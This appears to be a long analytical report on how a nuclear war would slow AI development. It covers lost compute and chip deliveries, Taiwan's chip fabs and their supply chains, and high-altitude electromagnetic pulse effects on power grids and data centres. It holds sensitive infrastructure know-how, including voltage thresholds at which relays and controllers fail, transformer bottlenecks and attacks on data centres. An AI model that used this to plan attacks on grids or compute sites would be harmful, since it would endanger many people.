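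| New chips after losing 90 percent | Stock after 1 year | Stock after 2 years | Time to regain the old stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All planned deliveries | 210 | 810 | 7 months |
| A tenth of planned deliveries | 30 | 90 | 2.1 years |
| A tenth of the last pre-war year's deliveries, with no growth | 17 | 23 | 13.5 years |
| None | 10 | 10 | Never |

A country that receives a tenth of its planned chip deliveries stays 2.1 years behind and never falls further back, because the plan triples every year and a tenth of it triples too. The maximal scenario in the strike model works in much the same way, at least before the damage to chip production, which is one reason its delays are years rather than decades. After a nuclear war, a small, constant supply is easier to imagine than one that triples every year. With a small, constant supply, making up the loss would take more than a decade, even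 if the chips never failed.

Real chips fail, and if a tenth of them failed each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the country with no deliveries would have 3.5 percent of its pre-war compute left after ten years. The country with small, constant deliveries would level off at about two thirds of its pre-war compute.

Deliveries of new chips soon matter more than the initial damage. After seven months, a country that lost 90 percent of its chips but kept its deliveries would have as many as a country that lost none and received no more, and it would then pull ahead. A nuclear war that ended the supply of chips could therefore hold back AI for longer than a conventional attack that destroyed most data centres, even if the war destroyed none.

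### Giving the surviving chips to one project

The defender in the strike model can respond by nationalising its compute. The government gives nine tenths of the surviving chips and of all later deliveries to the leading company, which uses them only for research and development. In the model, this almost cancels the delay from the medium scenario.

This is possible because, as Epoch AI finds, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI companies. Suppose that the leading company has a quarter of its country's compute and spends 37 percent of that on serving customers, the starting figure in the strike model. That leaves about 16 percent of the national compute for its research. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's chips and the government gives the company nine tenths of the rest, the company has 9 percent of the original total. Its research compute has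 then fallen by about 43 percent. At the usual growth rate, that is a lag of six months, compared with 2.1 years for a 90 percent loss.

With the same numbers, an attack would increase the leading company's research compute unless it destroyed more than about 82 percent of the country's total. The modeller found a similar result for attacks on the supply chain alone, and warns that a blockade of Taiwan could frighten the American government into giving its leading company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

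But chips are not interchangeable in this way. An attacker would probably hit the largest sites first, so the surviving chips would be spread across many smaller buildings, and some would be older. These chips could still run existing models and many experiments, but a frontier training run would require moving them together or finding a way to train across slow connections. The offset is also available only once, because the company cannot take over the rest of the country's compute again when its own chips wear out.

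The leading companies' compute is also growing faster than the world's total, and Epoch AI expects that they may use a much larger share of it within a few years. A government would then have less compute from elsewhere to give them, and an attack would set them back further.

### Applying the model to a nuclear war

The strike model was not built for nuclear war. In it, the defender still has a working government, economy and power grid, and the government pays whatever is necessary to keep the original schedule. The modeller acknowledges that private investors would be reluctant to build billion-dollar data centres that might be attacked, and that the results hold only if the state covers the shortfall.

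The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, around 2 percent of the country's GDP. If a war halved the economy, the same spending would take 4 percent of what was left, while the government also had to feed and house people from the ruined cities. Even a few drone strikes have made investors and governments more cautious. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United Arab Emirates is reportedly reviewing its plan for a very large AI campus after the Iranian attacks. War insurance in the Gulf has also become more expensive.

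The Gulf attacks did not stop the buildout elsewhere, and Epoch AI judged in April that even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail it. But the chips came from factories far from the fighting and most of the money came from countries that were not under attack, and neither would be true in a strategic nuclear exchange.

The model's finding that a country quickly makes up for the loss of its data centres does not apply to countries fighting a nuclear war. That recovery depends entirely on chip deliveries, which would stop if the war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, which take years to replace, or ended the trade that supplies them. Surviving data centres would also be idle wherever the grid was down.

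The share of compute destroyed is an input to the model, so the model doesn't estimate how much a nuclear war would destroy. A war confined to silos and military bases might leave most data centres intact. But the main practical obstacle to a conventional attack is having to destroy several dozen well-defended sites without provoking a nuclear response, and that obstacle would no longer exist once a nuclear war had begun. In the National Academies' US–China scenario, the two sides use 400 warheads, so neither would be short of weapons if it wanted to prevent the other from recovering.

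Pooling the surviving chips could still work, though less well. It requires a government that can find, protect and power them, which is much less demanding than requiring an economy that can buy new ones. However, the armed forces would compete for the same chips.

The finding that best applies to a nuclear war is that research slows by a smaller factor than compute falls. A separate calculation, also based on the AI Futures Project's model, compares a company whose compute stops growing with one that loses 90 percent of its compute and then gets no more. In the median case, the second company takes about six times as long to make the same progress, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes well before AI can automate coding, the median is closer to five.

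The slowdown depends on how much research suffers from a lack of experiments, and on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If compute falls by a factor of *k*, the slowdown is approximately

*k*^((ε + β) / (1 + β)).

Here ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1 percent, and β measures how much harder each software improvement is than the one before. If improvements never get harder, β is zero and the slowdown is *k*^ε, which is the fall in research effort. If software can hardly improve further, β is very large and the slowdown approaches the full factor of *k*, because the only way left to make a better model is to use more compute. With ε = 0.6 and β = 0.8, for example, a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold.

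If the remaining work on some advanced AI would take two years with pre-war compute and no growth, it would take about twelve years with a tenth of the chips, with an 80 percent interval of seven to sixteen. If ten years of work remained, it would take sixty. This range is much wider than the strike model's one to five years and includes delays of several decades.

Even these figures may be too low for a country that has been through a nuclear war. The calculation assumes that the company keeps its researchers and its best model, and that its chips never wear out. It also treats progress as one continuous training run, but a project that had lost its weights might have to start again from an older open-weight model. However, survivors who managed to get some new chips would make faster progress.

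A bystander state might lose no data centres and still have a working government and grid, so it would meet more of the strike model's assumptions than either belligerent would. It could also take over foreign-owned chips on its territory within days. But it would start with only a small share of the 18 percent of compute outside the United States and China.

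## Losing the chip factories of Taiwan and their suppliers

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's leading AI processors. If its Taiwanese fabs stopped for good, most deliveries of new AI chips would end within months, and a country that had lost its data centres could not catch up as quickly as the strike model suggests. How long the shortage lasted would depend on which other countries survived the war, because no country makes an AI chip on its own.

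### From design to finished chip

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most AI chips, using software that also comes mainly from American firms. Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips. Chip designs are stored as files, so copies would probably survive a war. But engineers tailor each design to one factory's manufacturing process, and adapting it to another usually takes a year or more.

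The fab builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material. Chipmakers label each generation of the process in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip.

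The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and it depends on mirrors and lasers from Germany. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, can reach about 7 nm if the fab prints some layers several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Most of the other machines in a fab come from the United States and Japan.

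An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it. A packaging plant joins the two.

| Step | Able to do it in 2026 | Trying to, or some way behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) for EUV; ASML and Nikon (Japan) for advanced DUV | China |
| Processors | TSMC (Taiwan and Arizona), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States and Ireland) | Rapidus (Japan), SMIC (China, about 7 nm) |
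| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (an American company with fabs in Japan and Taiwan) | CXMT (China) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), Intel (United States) | TSMC in Arizona, Rapidus |

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The company aims to make 3 nm chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and 2 nm chips by the end of the decade. It began early work on a packaging plant there only this year, so for now the United States can make more AI processors than it can package into working products.

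Japan's contender is Rapidus, a state-backed company with a single fab on the northern island of Hokkaido. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company has a working EUV machine and a 2 nm prototype, but no customer has committed to buying in volume. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes trouble with the small memory cells that every processor contains. Rapidus still plans to make simpler chips from late 2027, but it has delayed its AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026).

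China is trying to build the whole chip supply chain at home, and lithography is the weakest part. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered the country's first five advanced DUV machines, for 28 nm chips, in July. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130, and reports that China's EUV prototype has not made any chips. Another Chinese company has shown a 15-watt EUV light source, which *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates is three to five years from mass production. ASML's light sources produce several hundred watts, and a machine with a weak source can process very few wafers an hour.

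### Why an undamaged fab could stop

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's fabs "not operable". He explained that the fabs depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis, NBC Bay Area reported. Liu had a motive to say this, since an invader who believed him would have less reason to invade, but his explanation fits how fabs work. Toolmakers keep engineers close to TSMC's fabs because the machines need constant attention, and many photoresists spoil within months, so fabs can't stockpile them for years.

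Fabs are also unusually sensitive to small faults. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, one mistake in hundreds of steps can make a chip worthless. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab in Japan dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The fab took two days to return to full operation, and the company lost a fifth of its output for the quarter. In 2019, a 13-minute power cut at another fab reduced the world's flash memory output that quarter by about 16 percent.

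After a nuclear exchange, a fab would halt production if a German or American supplier no longer existed, even if the fab's own country had stable power and plenty of engineers. Foreign suppliers might also refuse to help a seized fab.

### The gas and helium shortages of 2026

The Iran war tested how chipmakers cope when they lose an important input. From the end of February, the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, which cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Gas prices in Asia and Europe rose by about 70 percent. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas.

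Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* argued in April 2026 that the war would probably not interrupt AI chip production. TSMC used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 but paid only around $3 billion for it, a few percent of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten the fabs. Epoch AI expected that if Taiwan had to ration electricity, the fabs would be the last industrial customers to lose it.

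Helium was the greater worry, because fabs use it to cool wafers and have no affordable substitute. Qatar had supplied about 30 percent of the world's helium. Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). A consultant cited by Tom's Hardware estimated that chipmakers can store only about six weeks' supply.

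Chip factories kept running after Qatar's helium supply was cut off. By July, the United States had become the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). In November, with Qatar's supply still cut off, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Chipmakers use perhaps a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid most other buyers, so the 70 percent of world supply that remained was enough for them.

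This is encouraging for a war in which only one supplier is lost. But the United States replaced Qatar, and it would be fighting in most of the nuclear wars relevant here. Other producers responded to the shortage by limiting exports. Russia restricted them in April, according to St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026), and China banned them in July. A country that stayed out of the war might therefore be unable to buy helium even if it had the money.

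A nuclear war would also cut off many inputs at once. South Korea's government listed 14 chipmaking materials that the Iran war put at risk, including bromine, 90 percent of which the country imported from Israel. One expert told Fortune (2026) that losing just a few of these materials could destabilise the whole process, because each stage of production depends on the one before.

### How long a new fab takes

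In peacetime, a leading fab outside Taiwan takes roughly three to five years to bring into production. TSMC chose its Arizona site in 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. By December 2022, it had begun building a second Arizona fab, where it planned to make 3 nm chips by 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It later delayed production to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026).

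Equipment takes up much of this time. Builders finished the second fab's structure in 2025, but the machines were not due to be moved in until the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Engineers then need most of a year to install them and get the line producing good chips reliably. A buyer typically waits a year or more for an EUV machine, even when all of ASML's suppliers are working normally.

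TSMC can build fabs faster in Taiwan than abroad because the builders, suppliers and experienced engineers are already nearby. It plans to start production at another 3 nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026), less than two years after the October report. TSMC would lose this advantage if Taiwan's chip industry were destroyed.

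Chip shortages can last for years even when almost no fabs are permanently lost. The shortage that began in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted demand for electronics, did not fully end until 2023. A fire in Japan and a winter storm in Texas each stopped some production temporarily. The shortage eased partly because demand for phones and computers fell. After a nuclear war, that demand would probably collapse, freeing capacity at surviving fabs.

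### Branwen's argument about economies of scale

Branwen argues that it would not work well to replace large, vulnerable fabs with many small ones, as survivors might try to do. The essay, from the early 2010s, is about whether governments could slow computing by controlling fabs. Its central claim is that chipmaking is concentrated because small-scale production costs far too much.

A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010. As costs rose, the number of manufacturers fell from 20 that could make 130 nm chips to only five that could make 22 or 20 nm chips. Low wages give a newcomer little advantage, since labour accounts for less than a tenth of the cost in newer fabs. Fabs also get better and cheaper with experience, so one that makes few chips improves slowly. Branwen expects that if every large fab disappeared, people would make chips by hand in small quantities,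 and each further advance would make a batch more expensive.

Branwen argues that concentrating the industry saves so much money that spreading it out would itself raise prices and slow progress. If the savings were small, the industry would spread out as soon as concentration became dangerous.

Branwen also looks at how long past disruptions lasted. In 1993, an explosion at one Japanese factory cut off 60 percent of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packages. The industry found alternatives within a week, but spot prices for memory more than doubled in a month. The shortage lasted until the end of 1995, partly for reasons other than the explosion.

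The Thai floods of 2011, which struck a hub that made a quarter of the world's hard drives, are better evidence. Shipments took almost a year to recover, and the storage company Backblaze did not pay its pre-flood price per gigabyte again until September 2013. Branwen predicted that prices would go back to halving every year, without a period of faster decline as delayed improvements reached the market. A dollar would then have bought 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. The industry had merged into three companies in the meantime, which may explain much of the slowdown, but the case does not support the idea that production returns to its old trend.

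The cost of building a chip factory has kept rising since Branwen wrote. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* puts the cost of a new plant in Taiwan at $48.5 billion, which implies that costs have doubled about every five years since 2010. Only three companies now make the most advanced processors. But demand for phones and then AI has kept new fabs very profitable, although simple models Branwen cited had them becoming unprofitable between 2015 and 2025. Governments and customers have also pushed companies to build in more countries, and TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown from $12 billion to $265 billion.

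The knowledge still belongs to very few companies, but one of them now has a working fab on another continent. Rapidus is a good test of whether a newcomer can enter the industry with enough state support, and its difficulties so far support Branwen's view. Even so, Branwen thought smaller attacks, on one country and its neighbours, would delay progress by years rather than decades, because the industry would rebuild elsewhere and expand its remaining fabs.

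### Would output fall to the level of the early 2000s?

A much gloomier claim circulated on an AI risk forum is that without Taiwan, world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years, because the fabs, tools and engineers' know-how would take so long to replace.

Part of this rests on the statement that TSMC makes over half of the world's semiconductors. TSMC has over half of the foundry market, which is the market for chips made for other companies. The foundry market excludes most memory chips and the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. Taiwan as a whole has 18 percent of world production capacity, the same as South Korea, according to industry figures that Tom's Hardware quotes. If capacity grows by about 6 percent a year, losing 18 percent sets the total back by a little over three years.

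The claim is closer to the truth for AI chips, where the initial loss would be nearly total. But the survivors would not have to go back to the technology of the early 2000s, when the best chips were made at about 130 or 90 nm, because South Korea, the United States and China can already make processors several generations more advanced.

Defenders of the claim have two better arguments. The first is that fabs elsewhere need Taiwanese materials and parts that would take years to replace. Losing these could stop production in other countries for a time, though those fabs would have strong reasons to find substitutes. The second is that TSMC's expertise lies with its engineers, and training a new workforce might take a generation. According to the City of Phoenix, TSMC says its first Arizona fab gets about as many good chips from each wafer as its fabs in Taiwan, so the expertise can be transferred.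 But Taiwanese engineers helped transfer it, and nobody has shown that the Arizona staff could start producing the next generation of chips without them. Fifteen years seems too long if South Korea, Japan and the toolmakers survive, but it is more plausible if they don't.

### What the survivors could make

Older chips can do the same AI work, but it takes more of them and more electricity. The table uses Nvidia's published figures for peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training.

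| Process | Nvidia chip | Chips needed to match one H100 | Electricity for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | H100 (2022) | 1 | 1 |
| 7 nm | A100 (2020) | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| 12 nm | V100 (2017) | 7.9 | 3.4 times |
| 16 nm | P100 (2016) | 47 | 20 times |

The V100's 12 nm process was only a refinement of the P100's 16 nm one. The V100 is much better mainly because Nvidia added circuits designed for AI. Survivors would know about those circuits, so they could make much better chips on an old process than engineers did when it was new. Moving from 28 to 16 nm roughly doubled the number of transistors in a given area and cut power use by 60 to 70 percent. A V100-style chip made on a 28 nm process would therefore have about half the V100's performance, and matching one H100 would take around 16 of them and ten times the electricity.

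| Lost in the war | Best new chips | Where | Chips to match one H100 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2 to 4 nm | South Korea, United States | 1 or fewer | The same or less |
| Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7 to 12 nm, once supplies for EUV run out | United States, China | 3 to 8 | 2 to 3.4 times |
| Also the Dutch, German and American toolmakers | 28 nm | China | About 16 | About 10 times |

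If only Taiwan is lost, new chips would be nearly as good as before, but there would be fewer of them. Production might recover sooner than TSMC's market share suggests. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. If 40 of them work, a line that finishes 10,000 wafers a month can make 4.8 million a year, equivalent to more than a quarter of the world's present stock of AI compute. TSMC plans to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month in Arizona, although Apple and other customers want them too. South Korea would still make the memory. Packaging would limit output, and expanding it would probably take a few years. Losing only Taiwan is much more plausible in a limited war over the island than in a full US–China exchange.

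Losing South Korea and Japan as well would remove most of the world's production of high-bandwidth memory. Japan also makes nearly all the photoresist for EUV lithography, about half of all silicon wafers, and the machines that coat wafers with resist. American fabs could keep making their best chips until their stocks of Japanese materials ran out. They might then have to use DUV processes while chemical companies in the United States and Europe learned to replace the Japanese products, which could take several years. If the United States had been struck too, Europe would have Intel's advanced plant in Ireland, but most other European processor fabs use 22 nm or older processes.

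The loss of the toolmakers would do the most lasting damage. Nobody could buy a new EUV machine, and the existing ones would fail as spare parts ran out. China, a likely belligerent, would be the only country with a nearly complete tool industry of its own, at 28 nm, a generation that dates from about 2011. If China's factories were also destroyed, places such as Singapore could run their existing 28 nm and older fabs only for as long as they could repair them.

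A US–Russia war could instead destroy the Dutch, German and American toolmakers but leave Taiwan, South Korea and Japan untouched. The world's best fabs would then run on their existing machines and whatever spare parts they had. Japanese companies could keep some production of older-generation chips going, since Nikon makes DUV lithography machines and other Japanese firms make much of the remaining equipment.

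Even 28 nm chips would allow a serious AI project. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 7 megawatts for the chips alone. An equivalent 28 nm cluster would need about 160,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power, which a medium-sized power station could supply. At 40 good chips per wafer, a fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month could make the 4,000 wafers needed in less than two weeks. The same fab would need more than fifty years to match today's world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

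These figures cover only arithmetic, and memory could be a worse constraint. To generate text, a chip has to read much of the model from memory repeatedly. Google's first AI chip, a 28 nm design from 2015, could read 34 gigabytes a second from its memory, while an H100 can read 3,350. Ordinary graphics memory would close much of that gap if anyone still made it. Survivors would also need a year or more to adapt a chip design to the fab. The same production lines would have to supply chips for power stations, vehicles and hospitals.

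## High-altitude nuclear explosions and the power grid

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which could bring down the power grid. A country whose AI chips all survived a nuclear war could therefore be unable to run them. Most of what engineers know about the effects of a real pulse comes from tests over the Pacific and Kazakhstan in 1962, the last year any country tested a nuclear weapon at such heights.

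### The tests of 1962

In July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Some 30 strings of streetlights, about 1 percent of the total, went out in and around Honolulu, 1,445 kilometres away. Burglar alarms and air-raid sirens also went off, and a microwave telephone link failed (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010, *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*). Nobody reported damage to the power grid.

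Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, worked out why so few lights failed. The strings that went out had fuse-like discs that broke down at about 1,000 to 1,200 volts. Vittitoe estimated that the pulse put 950 volts across one of these discs on one street. Strings that ran in other directions would have picked up less. No lamps failed, although the pulse probably drove about ten times as much current through them as their own protective discs should have tolerated. Engineers later tested a dozen of the lamp discs with pulses at five times their rated voltage, but the pulses were too brief to damage any.

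The Soviet test did more harm. On 22 October, a 300-kiloton warhead exploded 290 kilometres above central Kazakhstan, which had towns and industry. Emanuelson's *Soviet Test 184*, an engineer's compilation of published accounts, describes a 570-kilometre overhead telephone line on which every fuse blew. A long underground power cable also failed, as did radios about 600 kilometres from the explosion and a radar about 1,000 kilometres away. Military diesel generators broke down some time after the tests, when their weakened insulation gave way.

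A power station in the city of Karaganda caught fire. According to some accounts, it was completely destroyed, but the only support Emanuelson could find for this was one sentence in the notes of a 1995 meeting between Russian and American scientists. Russia has released only a small part of its data, and none from the area where the pulse was probably strongest. The published accounts list failures without counting what survived, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

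Neither test shows how modern equipment would fare. Hawaii was near the edge of the exposed area, and the electronics of 1962 used vacuum tubes and heavy metal cases. Today's circuits work at much lower voltages.

### The fast, intermediate and slow pulses

The fast pulse, which engineers call E1, begins with gamma rays from the explosion. The rays knock electrons out of air molecules between about 20 and 40 kilometres above the ground. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off radio waves. The gamma rays and radio waves both travel at the speed of light, so the waves from each layer of air combine into a single pulse. At the ground, the pulse peaks within nanoseconds and is over in about a microsecond.

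Cables act as antennas for this pulse. In calculations by Savage and colleagues, a 100-metre overhead line picked up between 2,000 and 6,000 volts on average, depending on the scenario. A line ten times as long picked up only about 1,000 volts more. Even short cables can therefore bring in enough voltage to damage electronics that normally handle a few volts.

The intermediate pulse (E2) resembles the effect of a nearby lightning strike. It is hundreds of times weaker than the fast pulse at its worst, and grids already have lightning protection.

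The slow pulse (E3) comes from the explosion's disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field and can last for minutes. Its field is only tens of volts per kilometre, but the voltage grows with the length of the line. At 30 volts per kilometre, a 100-kilometre transmission line picks up 3,000 volts, which drives a nearly steady current through the transformers at its ends. Transformers are built for alternating current, and a steady current pushes their iron cores to their magnetic limit. The transformers then overheat and draw far more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields but does no useful work. If many transformers do this at once, the voltage across a region can collapse.

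By Soviet estimates, the fast pulse drove 1,500 to 3,400 amperes through the Kazakh telephone line, but too briefly to melt its one-ampere fuses. The slow pulse drove only about four amperes, but it lasted long enough to blow all the fuses.

### How long would a blackout last?

The gravest warnings have come from the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2001. Its *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) said large parts of the grid would certainly collapse after a high-altitude nuclear attack unless the country protected critical equipment and prepared to restore power quickly. Its *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) added that a nationwide blackout could plausibly last a year or longer, and that a large fraction of Americans could die from hunger, disease and social collapse.

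Part of the argument is that repairs depend on services and supplies that a blackout disrupts. Grid operators rely on communications, phone networks rely on power, and repair crews need fuel and food. Commission staff modelled a phone network and a hypothetical power grid that depended on each other, and found that recovery took much longer than for either alone.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, reached a milder conclusion in 2019 after a three-year study. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, EPRI found that the fast and slow pulses together could black out a region but not the whole country, and that they would damage few large transformers. EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts.

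That estimate assumes that utilities have already installed protection against the fast pulse, which no rule required them to do in 2019. EPRI also studied only the transmission system, and its researcher Randy Horton warned in the EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that people should not conclude it had solved the problem. The study left out power stations, and without them the grid cannot supply electricity even if its lines are intact.

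The two sides also assumed different attacks. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) objects that EPRI considered one weapon rather than several and did not use the Soviet measurements. The commission had used those measurements to derive a slow pulse of 85 volts per kilometre for utilities to plan for. For a war between major powers, several explosions seem a safer assumption than one.

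They also disagree about relays, which disconnect a faulty line before it damages other equipment. According to the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), relay trouble began at 3,000 to 5,000 volts in the commission's tests and at 15,000 in EPRI's. Both results may be right, since the two groups tested different relays. Savage and colleagues calculated that substation control cables would typically pick up only a few hundred volts, but the worst 1 percent might pick up around 10,000. Most relays would then keep working on either set of tests, and a minority would fail at the same instant across the exposed area.

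In the commission's tests, the fast pulse disrupted one modern relay without destroying it, and the relay worked again after someone turned it off and on. But many substations have no staff, so somebody would have to drive to each one to restart its relays. Thousands of visits would take days or weeks even in a country with fuel and working phones.

Later research has addressed some of what EPRI left out. *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies* (Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2022) proposes ways for operators to limit the slow pulse's effects from the control room. Daily Energy Insider's *Oak Ridge researchers guide study of high-altitude EMP threats to power plants* reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have combined measurements and simulations into a tool that power companies can use to predict the effects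 on their own plants. Neither project establishes how much of a national grid would fail.

### Transformers

A blackout would probably last years rather than weeks only if many large transformers were lost. Solar storms affect a grid much as the slow pulse does. In March 1989, one took Quebec's grid from normal operation to complete collapse in 92 seconds. Most customers had power again within about nine hours, because most of the equipment had survived.

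Emanuelson cites studies estimating that a disturbance ten times as strong as Quebec's would damage about 365 large transformers in the United States and leave 40 percent of the population without power for four to ten years. A solar storm can last for hours, whereas the slow pulse over Kazakhstan peaked after 20 seconds and faded over the next minute or so. Transformers take time to overheat, so a pulse should destroy fewer of them than a storm of the same peak strength. This supports EPRI's finding, although repeated explosions would weaken the argument.

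Replacement transformers have become harder to get. The EPRI Journal reported in 2017 that a large transformer took up to 18 months to design and build. By late 2025, the wait was more than two years, and in some cases more than four, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*. The wait is probably similar in 2026. The United States has only two plants that can make the largest units, and China produces over 70 percent of the world's transformer steel. A war with China would cut off much of that steel even if no warhead hit an American factory.

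The data-centre building boom causes some of the transformer shortage, so a government could seize transformers meant for new sites and use them for repairs. They would not always fit, because manufacturers build many large transformers to order.

### What would happen to a data centre

No published test appears to show what a nuclear pulse would do to a modern AI server or to the cooling system of a large data centre. The closest evidence is from tests that Savage and colleagues describe, in which engineers sent fast pulses into the sockets of an ordinary PC and a small network switch. The switch stopped working at 2,000 to 2,500 volts but recovered after a restart. The PC's network connections stopped working at 4,500 to 5,000 volts and also recovered. A serial port failed permanently at 750 volts, but the power socket withstood 8,000 volts, the highest level tested.

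The fast pulse could put 1,000 to 10,000 volts on cables inside an ordinary building, so it could well damage equipment in a data centre. But AI clusters use a great deal of optical fibre, which carries no surge if it has no metal parts. Metal racks and reinforced walls also block some of the pulse. The slow pulse would not directly threaten the servers, since even at 85 volts per kilometre it would produce only 17 volts across a 200-metre building. Most spare chips in a warehouse should survive because they have no cables attached.

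An AI data centre's cooling may be more vulnerable than its chips. Pumps, valves and chillers depend on industrial controllers, and two inexpensive models in the commission's tests were damaged at between about 600 and several thousand volts. If cooling stopped, the data centre would have to shut down within minutes, even with every chip intact. Replacing a few hundred controllers is a small job in peacetime, but after a pulse every factory, waterworks and power station in the region might need the same parts.

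Backup generators would not keep a training run going for long. Data centres commonly store enough diesel for one to three days, and a site that draws 100 megawatts would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day. A government would almost certainly send that fuel to hospitals and water pumps. The EMP Commission also warns that generators and battery backup systems are vulnerable, and the delayed failures in Kazakhstan suggest that a generator that starts normally could still break down later. A single server with eight good chips needs only about 10 kilowatts, or about 70 litres of diesel a day, so almost any place with a working generator could still run an existing model.

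Some AI data centres have their own power plants, usually gas turbines. The power travels a short distance, so the slow pulse has little line to act on, and the site need not wait for the grid to recover. But the control systems are as exposed to the fast pulse as those at any other site. The turbines also need gas, and pipelines rely on electronic controls and, in places, on electric compressors. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts at gas facilities reduced the fuel supply to power stations, which made the blackout worse. A nearby hydroelectric dam, or a plant that has fuel on site and can start without outside power, would be safer than a plant that depends on a long pipeline.

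A large training run does not need a national grid. A 100-megawatt site uses about one part in 5,000 of American electricity, and a few engineers could in principle restore one power station, one power line and one data centre long before the rest of the country had power. Doing so would depend on a political decision by the government to allow it.

### How long training would stop

A pulse alone would leave the population, including its engineers, alive and nearly all buildings intact. Other regions could send repair crews and parts. If Taiwan and the shipping routes were unharmed, chip deliveries could continue and would soon replace any chips the pulse had ruined. But a nuclear attack on a major power's grid would invite retaliation, so a war between major powers might not stay limited to pulse attacks for long.

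Strikes on cities would make the grid much harder to repair. Engineers would be dead, displaced or busy keeping people alive, and fallout could keep crews out of substations for weeks. Transformer factories and fuel depots might be gone. However, ruined cities use little electricity, so undamaged power stations and transformers nearby would be available for other uses. Some transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes and require special railway wagons to move.

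The estimates below are rough judgements, with no model behind them. They apply to a country under the pulse.

| Case | Power for a large data centre | Large-scale training impossible for |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse alone, with damage as EPRI expects | Back in days or weeks | One to three months |
| Pulse alone, with damage as the EMP Commission expects | A year or more from the grid, perhaps six months from a dedicated plant | Six months to two years |
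| Pulse together with strikes on cities | Years, and only in some regions | Three to ten years |

In the first case, most of the delay comes from inspecting the site, replacing controllers and waiting for permission to use scarce power. The third range starts at three years because a country that had to replace large transformers would wait at least two years for them, even if the world's factories were intact. The delay could be shorter if the war spared a region with a data centre and a power station, and much longer if the government collapsed or too few chips survived to train anything large.

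The Earth's curvature also blocks the pulse beyond the horizon, which is about 1,900 kilometres away from the height of the Soviet test. Pulses from explosions over North America and China would not reach the grids of distant bystander states such as Australia. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) rates Australia as resilient to an unusually wide range of catastrophes.

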